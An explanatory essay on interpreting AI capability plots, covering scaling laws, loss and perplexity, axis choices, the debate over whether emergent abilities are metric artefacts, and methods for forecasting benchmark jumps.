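# How to read plots of AI capability: claims of emergence, selective reporting and extrapolation

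## What a capability plot shows and what people infer from it

A capability plot charts the performance of AI models against model size, training computation, cost or release date. Companies use these plots to decide how much to spend on the next model, and people who work on AI safety use them to guess what it will be able to do. Most of the argument about how to read them concerns language models, which learn by predicting text. Around 2020, researchers found that the average quality of these predictions improves with model size so regularly that a fitted formula, called a scaling law, can describe it. They also found that a large model had particular skills, such as adding three-digit numbers, that small models lacked. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) calls it paradoxical that the average is predictable while specific skills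 are not.

### The parts of a plot

OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 in several sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size). Ganguli and colleagues report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. A plot of these results, with parameters on the horizontal axis and the percentage of correct answers on the vertical axis, is shaped like a hockey stick.

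The vertical axis shows a score, calculated using a metric, which is a rule for turning a model's outputs into a number. Arithmetic tests often use exact match, which gives full credit for 579 when the answer is 579 and no credit for 578. Equal increases in score may not reflect equal increases in ability. The commentary *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* describes someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% to 88%. We can't conclude from those percentages that the person's maths improved by the same amount each time.

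Each dot is a model that somebody chose to test, and its height is an estimate. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index, on which GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) scores 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2. GPT-5.3 Codex, from two months later, scores 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. The second dot is higher, but the ranges overlap so much that we can't be sure which model is more capable.

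The trend line on a capability plot is an interpretation added to the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, took a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and redrew it without its trend lines, then with public models only, then with only the largest model family of each period. METR had argued against reading the data as a single jump. dprkay found that a jump at one new model family, Anthropic's Mythos, followed by a steeper slope, also fit the data points quite well. Readers who see only the published line are not shown this alternative.

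### Loss and benchmark scores

Loss, one of two kinds of score that recur in this literature, measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. Loss is the average, over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a probability of one tenth contributes 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction.

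Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's own losses on a fixed body of text, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The corresponding perplexities are roughly 2.7 and 2.5, so GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about two and a half equally likely tokens. These figures depend on how a model splits text into tokens, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* stresses is important when comparing different models.

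A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. Loss and benchmark scores tend to improve together, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine yes-or-no questions and 0.4 on a tenth, it gets nine right with a loss of 0.55. A second model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on eight of the questions and 0.45 on the other two gets only eight right, but has a lower loss of 0.20.

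With real models, the gap in capability at a similar loss can be much wider, because developers train them further after the text-prediction stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss from that stage but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

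### Axes and the curves that look straight on them

Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 on a logarithmic axis. The table shows where six model sizes fall, as a share of the axis's width, on a linear axis from 0 to 175 billion parameters and a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 175 billion.

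| Parameters (billions) | Position on linear axis | Position on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 10 | 6% | 62% |
| 13 | 7% | 65% |
| 100 | 57% | 93% |
| 175 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3's addition scores look different when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. On the logarithmic axis, the flat stretch near zero takes up more than half the width, and the climb from 8% to 80% happens in the last third. On the linear axis, all the small models fall in the leftmost 7%, and the plot looks like one long ramp. The long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise therefore appears only on the logarithmic axis. It reflects a real pattern, since the models did score near zero while their size grew many times over, but "sudden" here means sudden per tenfold increase in size.

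Most of the lines that people draw belong to one of three families of curve. An exponential, y = a × bᵗ, changes by the same factor in every equal step of time. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + t log b, which is a straight line in t. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 therefore gets steeper on linear axes but forms a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic.

A power law changes by the same factor whenever x grows by the same factor: y = a × x⁻ᵏ, or log y = log a − k log x. It looks straight only when both axes are logarithmic. The scaling laws for loss have this form. Take a made-up model series with a loss of 4 at one unit of computation and k = 0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 0.89, giving 3.57, 3.18, 2.83 and 2.52. On two logarithmic axes this is steady progress without a bend. On two linear axes the same numbers drop quickly and then seem to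 flatten out, since the first improvement of 0.43 cost 9 extra units and the last one, of 0.31, cost 9,000. Someone who calls the second picture a plateau and someone who calls the first one unstoppable are looking at identical data. (The line cannot stay straight forever in any case. Ganguli and colleagues note that text has some irreducible randomness, which sets a floor under the loss.)

A sigmoid rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Benchmark percentages often follow this shape because they cannot exceed 100%. For example, the formula y = x / (x + 100) gives 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% at x = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. These values trace an S when the x-axis is logarithmic. If the vertical axis is logarithmic too, the lower part of the curve is nearly straight, like a power law, before it flattens near 100%. If both axes are linear, the curve has no S shape because it is steepest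 at the start. A sigmoid in time is usually confused with an exponential, because its early part looks just like one when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is linear.

The sigmoid also shows why the spacing of the dots matters. If we test only the models at x = 1, 10 and 1,000, the scores are 1%, 9% and 91%, which looks like a leap even though the formula is smooth. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) raises this problem with the early evidence for sudden abilities, some of which came from about five models spread over a huge range of sizes.

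### How the emergence claim arose

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already noted the jump in arithmetic performance between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. It also reported that the largest model got 25–26% of four-digit problems right and 9–10% of five-digit ones. At the time, the regularity of scaling impressed people at least as much as the jumps. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, quotes one participant as saying that the growth of capabilities with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several others expected the trend to hold for much larger models.

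*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named these jumps "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a plot, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some model size and then climbs well above it. The paper collected dozens of cases from earlier work. On an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score began to climb at 13 billion parameters, while that of Google's LaMDA did not until 68 billion. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%.

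Results on Word in Context, a test of a model's grasp of word meanings, show how a flat line on a plot can be mistaken for a limit on what larger models can do. With one worked example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and they proposed building a different kind of model of similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, and it scored above chance.

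Some people infer from these plots that small models could not have been used to predict what large ones can do. A forecaster who had only the GPT-3 versions below 6 billion parameters would see addition scores all under 1%, and a line through them would stay near zero. The forecaster could not tell from those scores whether models would learn addition at 13 billion parameters or never learn it. The scaling law for loss wouldn't help, because it predicts an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is addition. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

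Strictly, the argument shows only that one cannot extrapolate *that score* from small models. Some other measurement of the same models might still give a warning, and Wei and colleagues looked for one. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they measured the loss on the correct answers and saw it improve at sizes where the ordinary score was still flat. Small models were getting better in a way the score missed. But the authors found nothing in the loss that told them at what size the score would take off, and they kept the label "emergent". (Critics soon argued that many of the jumps were artefacts of the metric.)

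They also did not treat the threshold as a fixed property of an ability. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) had not, perhaps because its training data was better. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, say the 2022 definition is the most used in the academic literature, but they prefer a stricter one that requires a new mechanism inside the model. Under that stricter definition, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

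### Two inferences and what hangs on them

People have concluded from plots like these that abilities arrive suddenly and unpredictably, and that a line which has been smooth so far will continue. These conclusions seem opposed, but many people hold both. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that steady improvement had carried the models of late 2025 across "an invisible capability line", after which they could handle much harder coding problems. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) also combines the two, describing scaling laws that predict loss and specific skills that appear unpredictably.

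If abilities arrive suddenly, a developer cannot learn what a large model will do by testing a small one, and would need to examine every model fully at its final size. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a harmful skill could appear in the same way as a harmless one like addition, and Wei and colleagues mention deception and the production of dangerous content as candidates. But if developers could have seen the skill coming by using a better-chosen score, they could have a warning well before the dangerous model exists, and it would be careless not to look for it.

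The second inference matters because safety plans depend on dates. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits for loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as a commitment by each laboratory not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Laboratories can prepare for such a limit only if they know roughly when the line will reach it.

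In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the models on OpenAI's chart, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

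The slow stretch of the loss curve could also be misread as a halt in AI progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. Anyone who took the flat curve for a halt was wrong about those years and about what came next. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. Its author doubts this but concedes that OpenAI used little test text, and mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. The factor of seven between the two slopes is therefore somewhat uncertain. The pace of improvement has changed on other measures too. On METR's chart of the length of tasks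 that AI can complete, the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for newer models, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Either inference can be right for one plot and wrong for another, so a reader has to examine each part of the plot separately. The order of these checks matters somewhat, since there is little point in fitting a curve to a jump that the scoring rule created.

1. Does the jump remain under a different metric, for instance one that gives partial credit?
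2. If it does, do more models and repeated training runs confirm it?
3. Which tasks, models and runs did the author leave out?
4. What happens to the shape if compute, loss, money or date replaces model size on the horizontal axis?
5. Do an exponential, a power law and a sigmoid all fit the points about equally well?
6. How far past the last point have forecasts of this kind held up before?
7. Does success on the plotted tasks carry over to real work?

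## Checking the score: how the choice of metric creates or removes a jump

GPT-3's addition scores come from exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a rule this strict can make steady improvement look like a jump. Their argument starts from the scaling law for loss and takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

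### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law with model size. The probability p that the model gives to the correct token is e^(−loss), by the definition of loss, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls. Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and we score the model's answer by exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability pᴸ.

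Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If we ignore insertions and deletions, the expected count is L × (1 − p), which is a straight line in p. For answers of ten tokens the numbers are:

| Probability of a correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
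|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Improving from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two mistakes per answer and raises the exact-match score by three points. Improving from 0.8 to 0.9 removes only one mistake but raises the score by 24 points. A plot of the exact-match scores in the middle column against model size will therefore look flat and then climb, while a plot of the mistake counts in the right-hand column will show a steady slope for the same models.

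The longer the answer, the larger a model must be before its exact-match score starts to climb. In a made-up family of models, the loss per answer token is 0.4 at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. On ten-token answers, exact match is 2% at 1 billion parameters, 14% at 10 billion, 37% at 100 billion and 61% at a trillion. On twenty-token answers, the same four models score 0.03%, 2%, 14% and 37%. Doubling the length moves the whole curve to the right by a factor of ten in model size. On one-token answers the curve has no flat stretch, since even the smallest model scores 67%.

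We can also apply the formula in reverse to GPT-3's three-digit additions. If we treat each answer as three separate digits, a score of 8% at 13 billion parameters means the model got about 43% of digits right, and 80% at 175 billion means about 93%. A power law for the loss through those two points gives an exact-match score of 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, which fits the reported scores of under 1%. So the formula can account for the flat stretch. But exact match doesn't explain the rise from 43% to 93% of digits, which is a large improvement for a 13-fold increase in size. It corresponds to an elevenfold fall in the loss per digit, and loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly than that.

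The assumption of independent mistakes is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the resulting error can be large. If a model gets 90% of tokens right but makes all its mistakes in one answer out of every ten, its exact-match score on ten-token answers is 90%, while the formula predicts 35%. The formula is best used for estimating the rough shape of a curve.

### Why a zero may not be zero

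In the table above, the model that gets half of its tokens right has a true exact-match score of 0.1%. If a tester gives it 100 questions, the chance that it gets none right is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If it gets none right, the plot will show a dot at zero, and readers will conclude that the model can't do the task. With 1,000 questions the chance of a zero is still 37%, and with about 3,000 it falls to 5%.

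We can use the same arithmetic to interpret a published score of zero. A model with a true accuracy of 3% has about a 5% chance of getting 0 out of 100, so a zero on 100 questions rules out little below 3%. More generally, a model that gets 0 out of n questions could still have a true accuracy of up to about 3/n. This is much less of a problem with edit distance. A hundred ten-token answers contain 1,000 tokens, and a model that gets about 500 of them right is easy to distinguish from one that knows nothing.

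Testers can measure very low success rates by writing more questions or by asking the same questions more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each question until one or two were correct, up to 100,000 tries, and divided the number of correct answers by the number of tries. They found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that would score zero on an ordinary test, and the rates rose steadily with model size.

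### Three tests of the argument

The formula shows that a strict metric could produce a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for evidence that this had happened in published results.

The researchers first tested arithmetic on the four sizes of GPT-3 that outsiders could query in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, and the scores improved steadily with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. As the formula predicts, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer,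 and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to answer length.

The outputs were the same in both plots, so only the scoring can explain the difference between them. The evidence that the graded curve is smooth is weaker, because the plot has no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and the line joining those two points could hide a jump.

The researchers next surveyed BIG-Bench, the source of many of the claimed jumps. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the difference between the highest and lowest results by the typical step from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared step). Results of 1, 17, 34 and 50 give a score of about 3, while 1, 2, 3 and 50 give 49. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of a jump on any task with any model family. A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so the researchers also used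 a list of jumps that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 emergence paper, had labelled by hand. Those jumps appeared under only four metrics, and over 92% of them appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading.

That 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores a task under several metrics, and that the jump doesn't appear under the others. They also found that jumps in the LaMDA models' scores under multiple-choice grading disappeared when they re-scored the tasks with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

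Finally, they tried to produce jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that strict marking is enough to create a jump, but not which of the published jumps arose that way.

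The paper's conclusion became more cautious in revision. The preprint said that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The final version says that it is "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed ones, and that language models may also have real emergent abilities.

### Multiple-choice questions have a threshold of their own

On multiple-choice questions, a jump can come from the way testers usually pick out the model's answer. It can't come from pᴸ, because there is no long answer to get right. Testers take the probability the model gives each option, rescale these to add up to 1, and count the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. With two options, the threshold is therefore 0.5, so a series of models that give the correct option probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51 get grades of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

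A benchmark averages many such steps, so the shape of its curve depends on how close together they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the score as the probability that a hidden graded quantity Z exceeds a cutoff τ. Suppose Z follows a bell curve across questions with a standard deviation of 1, and the smallest model's average is two units below τ. If each larger model raises the average by one unit, the scores are 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, because the questions are more alike in difficulty, the same gains produce scores of 0.003%, 2%, 50%, 98% and almost 100%.

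The cutoff also moves, because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct one of four options. If each wrong option gets 0.2, the model is right. If one wrong option gets 0.5, it is wrong. To predict the grade, a forecaster has to know how the probability of every option, including the wrong ones, will change with model size.

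They measured how much this matters across five model families and twelve benchmarks by calculating, for each question, how closely a model's score follows the computation used to train it. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer with the other options, this was true of only about 40%. Grading the answer as right or wrong lowered the figure further. Using the Brier score lowered it little but did not raise it, because that score also depends on the wrong options. In the example above, the Brier score is 0.48 when the model spreads the remaining probability evenly and about 0.62 when one wrong option gets 0.5 (lower is better). Switching to the Brier score can therefore remove a step from the plot but still leave a curve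 that is hard to forecast.

An appendix to the 2022 emergence paper fits this account. For three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options separately. The two averages moved together in the smaller models and diverged at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

### Partial credit that still jumps

Before Schaeffer's paper appeared, Wei and colleagues wrote that exact match on long answers might make many small improvements look like emergence, but they thought this explanation was incomplete at best. On three tasks where models write out an answer, they tried every metric that BIG-Bench offers, including several that give partial credit, and the jump stayed in the same place.

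Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of those partial-credit metrics are very uneven. BLEU, a metric for translations, multiplies the rates at which runs of one, two, three and four words match a reference text. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations of ROUGE-L-Sum, a metric for summaries, the score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. This weakens Wei's evidence but doesn't eliminate it, because the tasks also showed jumps under BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge the text and which the simulations don't cover.

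Even when a metric gives partial credit, a reader still needs to know how much the score changes when a model makes one fewer mistake, and whether that amount is about the same for weak and strong models.

### Wei's reply: the strict score may be the one we want

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps vanish under a softer metric but argues that this doesn't make them unimportant. If you ask a chatbot for 15 + 23, you want 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei adds that researchers build models to do well on benchmarks, so a benchmark should reward the behaviour people want.

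Many other tasks are like this. A program that fails to run because of one wrong character is useless until somebody fixes it, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. The same is true of the abilities that worry people who work on AI safety. A model that gets only nine of the ten steps needed for a cyberattack right will fail, and it becomes dangerous once it gets all ten right. If the strict score rises from 1% to 60% between two models, people can do much more with the second one, even if the probability of each token rose smoothly. Showing that the jump comes from pᴸ explains why it happens, but users will still experience it.

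The graded score can also measure the wrong thing. If the correct answer is 579, the answers 578 and 979 are both one edit away, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 400. A model could lower its edit distance by learning that sums of three-digit numbers usually have three or four digits, and by learning to guess the first digit, which is easy, without learning to carry. Its curve would rise smoothly, but we would learn little from it about the model's ability to add. For tasks such as unscrambling the letters of a word, Wei and colleagues thought exact match was the only sensible metric, because metrics that give credit word by word can't give partial credit for a one-word answer.

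There are even cases where the graded score conceals progress and the strict one reveals it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn pᴸ around and ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no mistake falls to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p). With p = 0.9 it is about 7 steps, with 0.99 it is 69, and with 0.999 it is 693. On a chart of accuracy per step, the move from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible, and somebody might well call it a plateau. Measured by the length of task that the model can finish, it is a tenfold gain. (Sinha and colleagues apply the formula to METR's chart of task lengths too.)

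Their experiments also show where the formula breaks down. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. At a constant 99% per step, accuracy would take 69 turns to fall to 50%, but even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, was below 50% within 15. The models made more mistakes per step as the task went on, partly because the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reason at length before they answer. A forecaster who measures p on short tasks and raises it to the power of L may therefore be much too optimistic about long ones.

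### Can a graded score predict the strict one?

Wei conceded that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let people predict a larger model's strict score, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth metric could do this. He also pointed out that loss is not always smooth, since it has a large kink on a task that asks models to convert phonetic symbols.

Much of the practical importance of Schaeffer's argument depends on this point. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes him as saying that if artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". His three tests don't establish that. They show that small models were improving before the strict score moved, but they don't show how to predict when it will move, which a forecaster needs to know.

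Hu and colleagues agree with Wei that a softer metric doesn't explain why the strict score rises sharply. They forecast the strict score directly, using the tiny success rates they found by repeated sampling. If exact match is e^(−L × loss) and loss is a power law in model size, then plotting log(−log(score)) against log(model size) gives a straight line. They fitted this line to models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On a set of programming problems, the best version of their method predicted 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%.

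That is the most impressive of their four results. The other predictions from the same version of the method were off by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value, which is good for scores as low as 0.26%. But the larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit, and no score was above 6%, so the steep part of the curve was not tested. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small differences. On five of eight further tasks, the scores rose faster than the formula allows, which a change of metric can't explain.

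In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues gave a model solutions written by a stronger one and measured how well it predicted each token, for example by how often the next token was among its top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the text of a good solution well. They used these measurements from the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on general loss and 5.5 for one based on the amount of computation.

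The improvement is uneven, since one of the simpler forecasts was more accurate on five of the ten benchmarks and the best token-level measure differed from task to task. Patel and colleagues also followed only one model through its training, so we don't yet know whether the method can use small models to predict the scores of large ones. The answer to Wei's question is therefore a partial yes. Graded measurements can sometimes predict a strict score, at least over short extrapolations or within a single training run, but nobody has a graded score that reliably predicts jumps in general.

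### Plotting both scores

Each kind of score can mislead, so the practical remedy is to plot both. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports both the share of translations that reach 80 points, a common standard for a usable translation, and the average score. The ranking of the models is stable between the two. A reader who can get the models' outputs can check a jump on someone else's plot as follows.

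1. Find out what a model must do to earn credit. Count the tokens or steps that all have to be right, or the options among which it chooses.
2. Mark the same outputs again with a graded score. For multiple-choice questions this requires the probabilities of the options. Keep the prompts and questions the same, or the comparison will mix two causes.
3. Put the two plots side by side with the same horizontal axis. Replace every zero on the strict plot with a range from 0 to 3/n, where n is the number of questions.
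4. Use only the models below the jump to predict, from the graded curve, the size at which the strict score should rise. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes this test, and it is more demanding than a judgement by eye that one curve looks smoother.

If the prediction is about right, the metric explains the jump well. If the graded score jumps at the same model size, the metric isn't the whole explanation, and the reader needs more models and repeated training runs to find out what else contributes. If the graded curve is smooth but the prediction is badly wrong, usually either mistakes are not independent or the graded score measures some other skill.

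The two plots answer different questions, and a caption should say which:

| Task | Question for the strict score | Question for the graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | How often is the whole sum right? | How many digits are wrong? |
| Multiple choice | How often does the correct option come first? | How much probability does it get? |
| Translation | How often is the result good enough to use? | How good is the average result? |
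| Long task | How often does the model finish without a mistake? | How often is a single step right? |

A company that wants to let a model make bank transfers without supervision needs the strict score, because getting most of the digits right is not enough. A safety team that wants to know whether the next model might be able to carry out a cyberattack should also look at the graded score, because the strict score may stay at zero until a model can already carry one out.

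## Testing whether a jump in ability is real

People who call an ability "emergent" usually claim that the score jumps as models grow, that something inside the model changes abruptly when it does, and that nobody could have predicted the jump. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Water boils abruptly, for example, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when it will boil.

To support the first claim, a researcher needs a graded score that also stays flat and then rises, with enough questions, model sizes and training runs to rule out luck. The second claim requires evidence from inside the model. Berti and colleagues would ask whether some simple mechanism in the network tracks the ability, whether altering that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the mechanism lets us predict the behaviour without knowing the individual weights. They report that researchers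 have not yet applied these tests to most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued. The third claim is the hardest to establish, because a failed forecast shows only that one method failed. A single successful forecast is enough to refute the claim for that ability.

### Jumps that survive a graded score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides some of the strongest evidence for the first claim. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on twelve datasets, and plotted the scores against loss instead of model size.

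On eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same.

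If an ability appears once loss falls to a certain level, the model size at which it appears depends on how the models were trained. Take a made-up family of models whose loss is 1.7 + N^(−0.3), where N is the number of parameters in billions, and suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.2. The loss is 2.7 at 1 billion parameters and reaches 2.2 at about 10 billion, so on a plot against size the ability seems to appear at 10 billion. If longer training lowers every model's loss by 0.1, it appears at about 5.5 billion instead. This may be why researchers kept finding smaller, better-trained models with abilities that people had thought exclusive to large ones.

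Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (lower is better). The probability of the correct option began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, but they argue that this early improvement was not learning. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that a model has become less overconfident.

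Du and colleagues make the same objection to the smooth Brier score curves that Schaeffer and colleagues drew for four BIG-Bench tasks. They suspect that Schaeffer's team divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model on those plots does better than it would by assigning equal probability to every option. Whether or not that guess is right, a plot of a graded score needs a line showing what a model would score if it ignored the question.

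The scores climb gradually once the loss falls to 2.2, so "jump" is a strong word for the change. The threshold also depends on only three long training runs, because the 28 smaller models that the group trained on up to 500 billion tokens never got clearly above guessing on those four datasets. The figure of 2.2 applies only to that text and that way of splitting it into tokens. The group also used graded scores only on the two multiple-choice exams, not on GSM8K, which has no answer options and where scores bend at the same loss.

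Other researchers have seen similar bends, though not on every task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found them on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, when they scored models by probability. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a graded score smoothed out the sharp rise on a Persian question-answering task, but not on MMLU or a BIG-Bench arithmetic task. When they used the raw probability of the correct option, without rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1, only MMLU still had a sharp rise.

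### The same model trained many times

Nearly all the plots so far have one training run at each model size. Training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a random order, so a second run with a different "seed" (the number that fixes these random choices) produces a different model. The two models usually have similar loss on ordinary text, but they can differ greatly in particular skills.

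Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. On a similar task, counting from one number to another, the researchers could pick one seed whose scores rose steadily with model size and another whose scores jumped, although the training was otherwise the same.

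For example, suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

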